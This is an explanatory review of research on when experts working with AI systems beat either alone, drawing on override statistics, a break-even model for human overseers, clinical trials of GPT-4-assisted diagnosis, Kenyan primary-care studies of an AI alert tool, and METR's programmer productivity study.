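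An expert can correct an AI system only if the expert is sometimes right when the AI is wrong. In Meehl's well-known example, a formula predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight, but someone who knows he has just broken his leg should override it. Campagner and colleagues formalize this "broken-leg" case as a condition that the expert must sometimes correctly contradict the AI both on patients who have the disease and on patients who don't. (They also restate it as the expert and the AI each sometimes being right where the other is wrong, which is a different requirement.) The condition only requires that such cases exist, but successful correction also requires that experts don't see too many exceptions where there are none.

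### Seven clinical datasets

Campagner and colleagues applied these conditions to seven datasets in which clinicians made a diagnosis unaided and later a final one with the AI's advice. The table gives the number of right and wrong overrides in each dataset, followed by the three accuracies.

| Task | Right overrides | Wrong overrides | Expert alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee lesions on MRI | 202 | 238 | 76% | 80% | 77% |
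| Heart rhythms on ECG | 71 | 102 | 59% | 70% | 66% |
| Bleeding risk on colonoscopy video | 410 | 649 | 73% | 83% | 78% |
| Inflammation in the small bowel | 336 | 350 | 78% | 81% | 80% |
| Ulcerative colitis activity | 494 | 345 | 83% | 80% | 84% |
| Spinal fractures on X-ray | 45 | 9 | 79% | 78% | 88% |
| Colorectal lesions on video | 954 | 251 | 77% | 73% | 80% |

Only the last three teams achieved synergy. For the knee scans, the identity gives (202 − 238) + (1 − 11), so the team got 46 fewer decisions right than the AI, a loss of 3 percentage points. For the colorectal lesions, it gives (954 − 251) + (245 − 173), so the team got 775 more of the 10,580 decisions right than the AI, a gain of 7.3 points. The team also got (827 − 540) + (245 − 173), or 359, more decisions right than the endoscopists alone, a gain of 3.4 points.

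When they disagreed with the AI, the radiologists mostly ignored it, while the endoscopists were selective about when to follow it. The radiologists, who were assessing knees, kept 91% of their right answers and 84% of their wrong ones. The endoscopists kept 64% of their right answers and only 23% of their wrong ones.

In all four datasets without synergy, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians and human correction failed, a pattern Campagner and colleagues call the "dominance trap". Their counts indicate that these clinicians overrode the AI too freely, whereas their paper suggests that a strong AI can make experts rely on it too much and stop correcting its errors. In the other three datasets, as in the knee study, clinicians wrongly overrode the AI far more often than they followed it into an error (102 times against 12, 649 against 75, and 350 against 61). A more accurate AI is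 right in more of the disagreements, so clinicians who habitually stick to their own view will wrongly override it more often, even if they trust it no more than before.

Five of the seven AI systems were simulated, and simulated systems may make errors on different cases than real ones would. Only the spinal and colorectal studies used real AI. Both showed synergy, but the colorectal result depends heavily on the method used to score the AI.

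In the original colorectal study, *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* (Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues, 2022), 21 endoscopists watched 504 video clips. The AI's diagnosis could change from frame to frame, so the endoscopists reported what they thought it was overall. In about 14% of viewings, they answered "uncertain" or said they hadn't noticed the AI's output. These responses all count as errors in the AI's score of 73%, and they make up about half of the errors attributed to it. An endoscopist who was right when the AI's output seemed uncertain therefore counts as having overridden it.

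When a computer program interpreted the AI's output instead, the AI scored 79.3%, just below the team's 80.2%, with "uncertain" still counted as an error. If the AI had been forced to choose in those cases and had guessed right half the time, it would have scored about 82%, and the synergy would have disappeared. The evidence of augmentation is stronger because it doesn't depend on the AI's score. But at least two weeks separated the endoscopists' first and final judgments, so they may have changed some answers for reasons unrelated to the AI. That may also explain why so many final decisions differed from an answer the endoscopist and the AI had agreed on.

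The study still shows how experts can tell good advice from bad. The endoscopists judged the AI's confidence from how steadily it displayed the same diagnosis and how often it displayed none. These were good clues, since the AI was right 67% of the time when its confidence seemed very low and 91% when it seemed very high. Endoscopists who had at first disagreed with the AI switched to its diagnosis 28% of the time when its confidence seemed very low and 89% when it seemed very high.

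### When a better AI makes the same overseer harmful

Suppose an overseer catches half of an AI's errors and overrides 3% of its right answers. The table shows the results over 1,000 cases as the AI improves and the overseer's rates stay the same.

| AI's error rate | Errors caught | Right answers spoiled | Change in accuracy from adding the overseer | Team's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 24 | +7.6 points | 12.4% |
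| 5% | 25 | 28.5 | −0.35 points | 5.35% |
| 1% | 5 | 29.7 | −2.47 points | 3.47% |

As the AI improves, the overseer has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil. Let e be the AI's error rate, c the share of its errors that the overseer corrects, and f the share of its right answers that the overseer makes wrong. The overseer changes accuracy by ce − f(1 − e), which is zero when e = f / (c + f). If the overseer corrects half of the errors and spoils 3% of the right answers, that threshold is 0.03 / 0.53, or about 5.7%. If the AI's error rate is lower than that, the AI would be more accurate alone.

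This harm is easy to miss because the team keeps improving. Its error rate falls from 12.4% to 3.47%, so a hospital that compares this year's team with last year's will see only progress. The hospital would have to compare the team with the AI alone to see that the overseer now causes about 30 of the team's 35 errors per 1,000 cases. When the AI errs on 1% of cases, an overseer who catches half its errors helps only if they spoil fewer than about one in 200 of its right answers.

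Catching many of the AI's errors was not enough for the knee radiologists to improve on it. When the AI was wrong, their final decision was right 66% of the time, compared with 42% for the endoscopists on the published counts. But when the AI was right, the radiologists' final decision was wrong 20% of the time, compared with 5.5% for the endoscopists. The break-even error rate, above which the expert improves on the AI, was therefore about 23% for the radiologists and 12% for the endoscopists. The knee AI erred on just under 20% of cases, which was below the radiologists' break-even rate.

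The calculation assumes that c and f stay the same as the AI improves. But an expert might learn to override a better AI less often, which would lower f, and the remaining errors might be harder to spot, which would lower c. The calculation also treats every error as equally serious. If the AI errs on 1% of cases, the expert spoils about six right answers for each error caught, so keeping the expert would reduce total harm only if the errors they caught were more than about six times as serious as the ones they introduced.

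### Why no fixed rule can guarantee a gain

A hospital might try to prevent bad overrides by replacing the expert's discretion with a rule, such as averaging the expert's and the AI's probabilities. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that no such rule comes with a guarantee unless it essentially always follows the same one of the two.

Peng and colleagues' theorem concerns yes-or-no questions, scored by the share of right answers. Each member gives a calibrated probability, so of all the patients to whom a member gives an 80% chance of illness, 80% are ill. A rule turns the members' probabilities into an answer, using no other information and always giving the same answer for the same probabilities. Peng and colleagues call a rule "reliable" if it is at least as accurate as the least accurate member in every possible setting. This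 is a far lower standard than synergy, yet the only rules that meet it follow the same member every time, except possibly when another member is completely certain.

The following example, built using the method in their proof, has 34 patients. The expert and the AI are both calibrated, and the rule is to diagnose illness when the average of their two probabilities is above 50%.

| Patients | Truth | Expert's probability of illness | AI's probability of illness | Average |
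|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | healthy | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| 12 | ill | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| 2 | ill | 100% | 40% | 70% |
| 3 | healthy | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| 12 | ill | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| 2 | ill | 40% | 100% | 70% |

The expert alone makes five mistakes, diagnosing illness in the three healthy patients given an 80% chance of illness and missing it in the two ill patients given 40%. The AI alone also makes five. The averaging rule results in six, because it classifies every patient as ill. Following whichever of the two is more confident results in the same six mistakes.

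In the table, the patient is healthy whenever one member gives 80% and the other 40%. A rule that used this pattern would classify all 34 patients correctly, but a hospital could discover it only by recording both members' answers together with the outcomes. Knowing how accurate each member is, or even how well each one judges its own confidence, isn't enough. Peng and colleagues conclude that a guarantee needs either this kind of joint record, which some deferral algorithms use, or independence between the members' predictions, which nobody can simply assume for an expert and an AI.

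The exception for certainty allows a useful arrangement in which one member normally decides and the other overrides only obvious mistakes. A calibrated member who gives a probability of 0% or 100% is never wrong, so following that member is always safe. Following a member who gives a probability of 95% is less safe, because that member is right in 95% of all such cases but may be wrong in most of those where the other member disagrees.

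Real experts can also be wrong when they feel certain. In the colorectal study, endoscopists who reported very high confidence in their first diagnosis were right only 85% of the time. The theorem's guarantee therefore does not apply when experts are simply told to override the AI "only when you are sure."

The theorem shows that any rule that doesn't meet its conditions will do worse than every member in some setting, but that setting may not resemble a particular hospital. The theorem also doesn't apply to every way of scoring predictions. If the score is the squared distance between the probability and the outcome, averaging is never worse than the worst member. And it doesn't cover an expert who rechecks the scan after a disagreement, because that expert is using details of the case beyond the two probabilities. Campagner and colleagues let the final decision depend on such details, so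 synergy is possible in their framework without a joint record.

### Errors that fall on different cases

Even a perfect way of settling disagreements can't help if the expert and the AI make the same mistakes. Suppose the expert makes 200 errors over 1,000 cases and the AI makes 100. How much a team could improve on the AI depends on how often those errors fall on the same cases, which is called error correlation.

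| How the errors fall | Both wrong | Only the AI wrong | Only the expert wrong | Best score from choosing between their answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The expert shares all the AI's errors | 100 | 0 | 100 | 90% |
| The errors are independent | 20 | 80 | 180 | 98% |
| The errors never coincide | 0 | 100 | 200 | 100% |

Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, proposes judging teams against the score in the last column, which comes from choosing the better answer in every case. He proves that no team can beat this score if it only chooses between its members' answers. The score is a good measure of how far a team falls short, but it seems too strict as a test of success, because a team that resolved every disagreement correctly would still show no gain.

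Getting near that score is hard even when the errors are independent. The expert can correct the AI in 80 cases but can spoil its answer in 180. To beat the AI, the expert must be more than 2.25 times as likely to keep their own answer when it is right as when it is wrong. If the AI makes only 10 errors, the numbers become 8 and 198, and the required ratio rises to about 25.

A team can make the choice easier by finding which kinds of case each member handles better. Suppose that an AI errs on 5% of ordinary scans and 25% of scans showing an implant, and that a radiologist errs on 15% of both. If the two kinds are equally common, each member errs on 15% overall. Using the AI for ordinary scans and the radiologist for scans showing an implant lowers the error rate to 10%. Ferrario describes a related 2022 result by Kate Donahue and colleagues, who assumed that the team's error rate on each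 kind of case lies between those of its members. Under that assumption, synergy is impossible if neither member's error rate varies between kinds of case, or if one member is at least as good as the other on every kind.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, measured how often people and machines make the same mistakes. They had 145 people and five image-recognition systems sort the same pictures into 16 categories, such as bears and ovens, with visual noise added to make the pictures harder to recognise. They then used a statistical model to combine the answers of two people, two machines, or one of each.

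The model estimated a correlation of about 0.4 between a person and a machine, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two machines. Because a machine's answers were less like a person's than another person's were, adding a machine could improve a person's answers more than adding a second person, even if the machine was less accurate. Similarly, adding a person to a more accurate machine could help more than adding another machine.

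This worked only when the person and the machine had fairly similar accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues calculated that the benefit would survive a wider gap in accuracy if the correlation between the two fell to zero, but that a large enough gap would still remove it. They compared mixed pairs with pairs of people and pairs of machines, which is a different test from whether a pair beats both of its members alone. The participants were not specialists, and the statistical model made the final decisions, so no one could override a correct answer with a wrong one. The experiment shows that people and machines differ in useful ways, but not whether an expert would use those differences well.

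Confidence helped the model use those differences. On the noisiest pictures, combined accuracy was 63.6% when the model had only the two answers, and 74.8% when it also had both members' confidence and could correct for the categories each tended to confuse.

An AI's training probably also affects how often it makes the same mistakes as the expert. Radiologists have difficulty catching mistakes that a system learned from radiologists' own labels. A system trained on biopsy results is more likely to be wrong on different cases than the radiologist, which would make it a more useful partner even at the same accuracy.

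Another difficulty is that people often use language models for new tasks without knowing how accurate the models are. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when a forecaster can be sure of benefiting from such a model. Their standard is augmentation, which means that the forecaster does better with the model than alone.

In the basic model, the forecaster works out how much of the AI's forecast they could have predicted from their own. They need a set of questions that both have answered, but they don't need to know the outcomes. The forecaster subtracts the predictable part and adjusts their own forecast slightly in the direction of what remains. If the AI's forecasts have at least some known minimum relationship to the truth, and its errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the forecaster's, a small enough adjustment is guaranteed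 to reduce the average squared error.

If the errors are positively correlated, the guarantee requires a better AI, a worse forecaster, or both. Byun and Wilder found that people's and language models' errors were positively correlated on forecasting and social-science questions. Instructions to the model, such as to focus on factors others may have missed, reduced the correlation but did not consistently remove it. A forecaster may still benefit from a model whose errors resemble their own, but needs evidence of the model's accuracy before relying on it.

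### Information that only one of them has

An expert and an AI are more likely to make errors on different cases when they know different things. A doctor can notice that a patient looks exhausted, while an AI can compare the patient's test results with thousands of earlier records. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, point out that two such pieces of information can be worth more together than the sum of their separate values.

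Suppose that 1% of patients have a disease and that doctors treat a patient only if the chance of disease is above 50%. The doctor notices a sign that is 20 times as common in patients with the disease as in others. This raises the odds from 1:99 to 20:99, a chance of about 17%. The AI finds a separate pattern in the patient's records that is equally strong evidence, so it also arrives at 17%. Working alone, neither would recommend treatment. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the combined odds are 400:99, or about 80%, and the doctor should treat the patient.

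This calculation goes wrong if the AI's 17% comes from the same sign the doctor noticed. The advice then adds nothing, and the chance is still 17%. A doctor who counts the advice as new evidence will arrive at 80% and treat a patient who probably doesn't have the disease. Amin and colleagues call this mistake correlation neglect. It can make an expert less accurate with good advice than without it, even if the expert has no bias for or against machines.

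Their model divides the effect of AI advice into the value of its new information and the loss from using it badly. The balance depends on overlap, the share of the AI's information that the expert already has. If overlap is low, even a weak AI helps the expert. At intermediate levels, a weak AI does harm because the expert double counts the information they share, and only a stronger AI makes the team better than both members. If overlap is high, the team is never the best choice, so the expert should work alone until the AI is good enough to replace them.

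If the AI keeps improving and the expert keeps making the same mistake, the AI alone eventually overtakes the team at every level of overlap. This is a mathematical result without experimental data, and it assumes that the AI draws on a fixed pool of information, so that overlap stays roughly constant as the AI improves. It agrees with the break-even calculation, in which an overseer with fixed habits becomes harmful once the AI is good enough. Experts can delay the point at which the AI overtakes the team by learning which parts of its advice are new to them. This could be easier if the AI listed the evidence behind its advice.

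## What have trials of experts working with AI found?

On average, the human-AI teams that researchers have tested did worse than the better of the two working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues searched 5,126 papers and kept 74, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that met their criteria, which included reporting scores for people alone, the AI alone and the two together. These papers described 106 experiments, which yielded 370 results because many experiments tried several versions of a task.

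### The average over 106 experiments

The experiments measured different things, such as accuracy, errors and quality, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result to a common scale called Hedges' g. It divides the difference between two average scores by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average:

g = J × (team's average − comparison average) / s

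Here s is the standard deviation of the two groups combined, and J corrects for the slight exaggeration of differences in small samples. With 20 people in each group, J is about 0.98. If individual scores on a 100-point test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of about 5 points. The last column of the table converts the main results to points on this example test.

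| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval | On the 100-point test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 | 6.4 points higher |
| Team against the better member | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 | 2.3 points lower |
| Same, where people were stronger than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 | 4.6 points higher |
| Same, where the AI was stronger than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 | 5.4 points lower |
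| Same, for decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 | 2.7 points lower |
| Same, for creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 | 1.9 points higher |

The average of −0.23 is a poor forecast for any particular team, because almost 98% of the variation in the comparisons between teams and their better member came from real differences between the experiments rather than chance.

The results depended a lot on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, adding the AI still helped them. When the AI was better, the team outscored people alone by 0.74 but scored 0.54 below the AI alone. The team closed roughly a little under three-fifths of the gap between people and the AI, and missed the rest because people overrode good advice or followed bad advice.

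The hotel-review and bird experiments show the same split, even though both used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI. The team did worse than the AI alone on reviews, where people were less accurate than the AI, and better than either alone on birds, where people were more accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. That may be true, but part of the pattern could arise because overriding the AI is more often a mistake when the AI is more accurate than the person.

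Comparing the team with whichever member scored higher also biases the result slightly against the team. The higher of two measured scores is more likely to include some good luck, so it tends to overstate how well that member performs. The effect should be small except in small experiments where the two members had similar scores.

In decision tasks, participants chose from fixed options, such as "genuine" or "fake", while in creation tasks they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Only 34 of the results came from creation tasks, and their average gain could be due to chance, but the difference from decision tasks was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues think creation tasks divide more naturally, since a person can supply the idea while the AI fills in the routine parts. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision,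 and the person then picked between the two answers.

Many participants were online workers or students rather than specialists. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference by type of participant, but the results varied so much that they could have missed one. Most of the systems also predate current language models, although the same researchers found the same pattern in a later analysis of generative AI.

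Publication bias is another possible problem, because journals may prefer some results to others. Vaccaro and colleagues found no sign of it and argue that it would probably favour papers in which collaboration succeeded, so it is unlikely to explain an average loss. They worry more about which tasks and arrangements researchers chose to study. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the average is weak evidence about other ways of working together.

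### Whether people had a chance to learn

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, blame the design of the experiments. They recorded which features of all 74 studies would have helped participants learn. The typical study had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no outcome feedback (being told the right answer after each case). Participants in such a study have little chance of learning how often the AI is wrong, let alone on which cases.

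Ten of the studies gave outcome feedback in at least one condition, and they supplied 98 of the 370 results. Compared with their better member, teams averaged +0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it. Neither figure was clearly different from zero, and Berger and colleagues call the evidence for a difference tentative.

Feedback mattered more when the AI explained its advice. Vaccaro and colleagues had found that explanations made no significant difference overall. Berger and colleagues found an average of +0.30 when participants had both explanations and feedback, and −0.31 when they had explanations alone. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues interpret this to mean that an explanation helps only people who can check it against the outcome and so learn when to believe it.

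The evidence for this idea is thin. Only 24 results came from teams with both explanations and feedback, and their average could still be zero. None of the studies randomly assigned which participants got feedback, so the ten studies may differ from the rest in some other way. The pattern held when Berger and colleagues checked each factor that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded, but ten studies can't rule out all the unrecorded factors.

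In three studies with case-by-case data, participants came to rely more on an AI that outperformed them when they had useful signals about it. This narrows the gap between the team and the AI alone, but people who copy the AI can at best equal it. To do better, they have to learn where it fails, and an AI that errs on 10% of cases gives them only about three examples in a session of 30. Doctors see far more cases than that, but they often learn the true diagnosis late or never.

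### Reviews of clinical studies

Studies of clinicians have had similar results. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, analysed 52 clinical studies and found that AI could improve clinicians' performance, but that a clinician and an AI together rarely did better than both the clinician alone and the AI alone. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones. Clinicians also gained more when they saw the case and the AI's output together than when they made their own judgment first.

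This last finding is a problem for hospitals that want doctors to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, to protect their independence. But it doesn't necessarily show that seeing the AI's answer from the start improves doctors' judgment. If the AI is more accurate than the doctors, anything that makes them follow it more often will raise their scores, even if they also follow more of its mistakes. With a weak AI, showing its answer from the start could lower their scores.

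Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies, of which 121 reported positive results. They warn against reading this as a success rate, because the studies measured different things, including accuracy, speed and whether users liked the tool. Of the 67 diagnostic studies that compared clinicians with and without AI, only 36 also gave a score for the AI alone. Many of the successes are therefore evidence that AI improved clinicians' performance (augmentation), but cannot show that clinicians with AI did better than either alone (synergy).

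### Physicians with a language model

In a widely known 2024 trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Ethan Goh, Robert Gallo and colleagues gave 50 physicians an hour to work on up to six written cases. They randomly chose which physicians could use GPT-4 in addition to the usual references. Graders scored the plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, the final diagnosis and the next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

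The physicians gained two points from using a tool that could outscore them by 18. Part of the gap may be due to how they prompted the AI rather than how they judged its answers. The researchers wrote the prompts for the AI-alone condition, whereas almost a third of the physicians had never used generative AI before.

A second trial by Goh and colleagues, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), had a better result. It tested 92 physicians on decisions about patient care, with information given in stages. Those with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 percentage points higher than those with conventional resources, and about the same as GPT-4 alone. But GPT-4 alone earned less than half the available marks, so matching it did not take a high score.

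In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues reused the diagnostic cases and marking scheme of the 2024 trial but changed how physicians worked with the model. They instructed GPT-4 to act as a structured partner and tested it with 70 physicians. In the "first opinion" group, physicians pasted in the case and read the AI's diagnoses before giving their own. In the "second opinion" group, they answered first, then pasted in the case and their answers. GPT-4 could then set out where its diagnoses and the physician's agreed and disagreed, criticise each one and discuss it with the physician.

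Physicians averaged 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% using conventional resources. The difference between 85% and 82% could be due to chance. Everett and colleagues reported the AI's score alone as 90% in their summary and 87% in their detailed results. They found no significant difference between the teams and the AI alone, but they had only 30 AI answers to compare, so they could easily have missed a gap of several points. The AI's score may also have been understated, because they asked it for seven next steps without asking it to rank them, and the graders marked the first three.

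The trial had no separate group without AI, so the 75% comes from the answers the second-opinion group gave before seeing the AI's. Their improvement therefore includes any benefit of thinking about the case again, but a second look alone seems unlikely to explain most of the improvement. On the final diagnosis and next steps, their marks went up in 52 cases and down in 12.

When GPT-4 gave its opinion after the physician, it often repeated the physician's diagnoses, even though the researchers had told it to analyse the case independently. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's first diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time when the AI had seen them, and 3% of the time when the AI went first. A second opinion that copies the first gives the physician false reassurance and makes the two more likely to share a mistake. Physicians who got the AI's opinion first scored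 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who got it second, which may be partly because their AI had not seen a physician's diagnoses.

Everett and colleagues credit the collaborative design for their better results than in the 2024 trial, since the AI alone scored about the same in both. This explanation is plausible but unproven. Only 8% of their physicians were new to generative AI, compared with 32% in 2024, and a member of the team first showed everyone how to paste the whole case into the system. A trial that randomly assigned physicians to plain GPT-4 or the customised version would separate the effect of the design from the effect of practice.

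In all these trials, the physicians read a finished description of a patient. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors instead held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In about half of them, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. The doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The gain would probably be smaller in an ordinary clinic, because the researchers had picked difficult cases and the doctors could not use reference materials with or without the assistant. The paper lists an affiliation with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

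The researchers also ran the assistant silently during the consultations in which doctors could not see it. When its leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not. Doctors and the assistant often made the same mistake because the case itself was misleading. The assistant's influence accounts for at most the 17-point difference, and with so few cases even that could be chance.

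### When the AI was the weaker member

*AI-Based EMG Reporting* (Gorenshtein, Weisblat and colleagues, 2025) found no gain from having physicians work with an AI, although the average from Vaccaro and colleagues suggests that experts who are better than an AI should gain from working with it. Three experienced physicians at a hospital in Haifa wrote reports on nerve and muscle tests for 200 patients. For half of the patients, chosen at random, a system built on a GPT-4o-class model wrote a draft and the physician revised it.

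The AI's drafts scored 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1, with half the marks for the findings and half for the diagnosis. Physicians' reports scored 0.94 whether the physicians worked alone or started from a draft.

The physicians corrected the AI, cutting its drafts from an average of 205 words to 93 and its recommendations from 3.5 per report to 0.5. They were a very effective safeguard against a weak system, but they did no better or worse than they would have without it. They also rated the tool poorly, giving it 1.7 out of 5 for both ease of use and reducing their workload. Gorenshtein and colleagues still suggest that it could save time on routine tests, which is hard to reconcile with those ratings.

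A score of 0.94 leaves little room for improvement, so an AI with the same faults might have helped less experienced physicians. These physicians already knew what to write, and the draft gave them more to delete, so using AI for a writing task does not guarantee the gain that Vaccaro and colleagues saw in creation tasks.

### AI advice in Kenyan clinics

Test cases cannot show whether patients benefit, and of the 26 studies of treatment decisions that Strong and colleagues found, only four measured patients' clinical outcomes. Outside mammography screening, two large studies at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, provide better evidence. Most patients there see clinical officers, who train for about three years and often work without a doctor to consult.

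Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to GPT-4o as they type. A green mark means it has found no problem, and a yellow one comes with advice. A red alert marks a serious concern, and the officer must acknowledge the alert before going on. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a visit in which an officer attributed a four-month-old boy's fever and stuffy nose to a cold. A yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate, so she listened to his heart and heard a whooshing sound. A specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

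*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Penda had randomly divided its clinicians between the two groups. Independent physicians then read the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which group they came from. The table gives the results for the main study period.

| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | Visits needed to avoid one error |
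|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 11 |
| Ordering tests | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

The physicians could judge only what the clinicians had written down, and the tool pushed clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, the median note was about 600 characters long in the group with the tool, compared with 490 in the other group. Some of the reduction in errors may therefore reflect fuller notes rather than better care, especially for history-taking, because the physicians couldn't tell whether a question missing from the notes had been asked. Two physicians reading the same visit also agreed only modestly more often than chance on whether it contained an error. OpenAI, whose model runs the tool, funded the study, and several of the study's authors came from the company.

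The clinicians seem to have learned from the alerts. At the start, in 45% of visits, the tool's first response to at least one part of the visit was red. By the end, this had fallen to 35%, so clinicians were avoiding more of the problems before the tool flagged them. In the comparison group, where the tool ran silently, the figure stayed between 45% and 50%. Clinicians may simply have learned to write what the tool checks for, but first alerts about treatment also fell, and fuller notes are a less likely explanation for that. Nobody tested whether the clinicians kept the improvement when working without the tool.

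Patients in the AI group did not clearly get better faster. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of them and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, but this difference could be due to chance, and about 60% of patients gave no answer. Whether patients sought care elsewhere was also a poor guide to the quality of their care. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to do so (7.9%, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones), perhaps because they had got what they wanted.

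Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a formal randomised trial in 16 of Penda's clinics, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). They assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and followed their patients for 14 days. They defined "treatment failure" as unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, unplanned emergency care, or harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians judged the cases without knowing which group each patient was in.

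The panel also rated the notes from 2,000 visits. Notes written with the tool had 1.74 times the odds of containing an appropriate diagnosis, and 1.71 times the odds of containing an appropriate treatment plan, compared with notes written without it. But treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%).

NPR reported this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, although the AI group had slightly more failures in the raw totals. The 23% is a reduction in the odds of failure after adjusting for differences between clinics and between officers. The adjustment is reasonable because the two groups' patients were spread differently across the clinics. At one clinic the AI group saw 1,088 patients and the other group saw 401, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often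 at some clinics, comparing the raw totals is misleading. The adjusted estimate is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

The trial could detect only a very large benefit. Agweyu and colleagues had planned to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from a tool that checks notes when most patients recover anyway. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, takes the result as a warning that improving a process may not improve care. Better notes are not enough to establish a benefit, but the trial does not rule one out.

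The officers also left much of the advice unused. The panel reviewed 1,000 of the AI's outputs from red alerts and judged 918 of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the officer's choice was clinically justified in only 284 cases. If the advice was as good as the panel believed, patients missed some of its benefit. Neither Kenyan study had an AI-only group, so neither can show what would have happened if the officers had followed every alert.

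### Experienced programmers

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested experts outside medicine in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen programmers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for years, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each task. The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had expected it to make them 24% faster, and after finishing they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

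That mistake should make anyone cautious about surveys of users. All the clinicians who answered Korom and colleagues' survey about AI Consult said it improved the quality of their care, and nearly all the physicians in Everett and colleagues' study said they would use the system they tried at work. They may be right, but the programmers also sincerely believed what they reported.

METR's later results suggest, though less firmly, that AI now speeds programmers up. It began a new round in August 2025 with newer tools and reported on it in February 2026. Programmers who had taken part before were about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits about 4% faster, but both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR considered the data unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others held back the tasks for which they most wanted AI,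 so the estimates probably understate the benefit. METR's earlier 2025 figure is therefore good evidence about one set of tools and one kind of expert, but it doesn't reliably show how much programmers gain from AI now.

### How the designs explain the differences

When an AI is more accurate than the experts, measuring how much of its lead the team gains makes trials easier to compare. In the hotel-review experiment, for example, the AI led by 18 points and the team gained 14 of them, or 78%.

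| Task | People alone | AI alone | Team | Share of the AI's lead gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 78% |
| Diagnosis with plain GPT-4, 2024 | 74% | 92% | 76% | 11% |
| Diagnosis with customised GPT-4 as second opinion | 75% | 87% | 82% | 58% |
| Diagnosis with customised GPT-4 as first opinion | 75% | 87% | 85% | 83% |

(The 2024 figures are medians and the others are averages. With 90% as the customised system's own score, the last two shares would be 47% and 67%.)

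The 2024 physicians stand out, most likely because they had to decide whether to consult GPT-4, what to ask and how much of the case to share. The online workers saw a prediction beside every review, and Everett and colleagues' physicians had to paste in the whole case. Penda had the same experience with an earlier version of its tool, which clinicians had to open by clicking a button and used in only about 60% of visits. The later version ran automatically, yet at first the clinicians who saw its alerts left almost as many serious problems unresolved as those who did not see them. That changed only after Penda made the tool faster and more reliable, coached its clinicians and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. The reduction in treatment errors rose from 4% in the first month to 13% in the main period.

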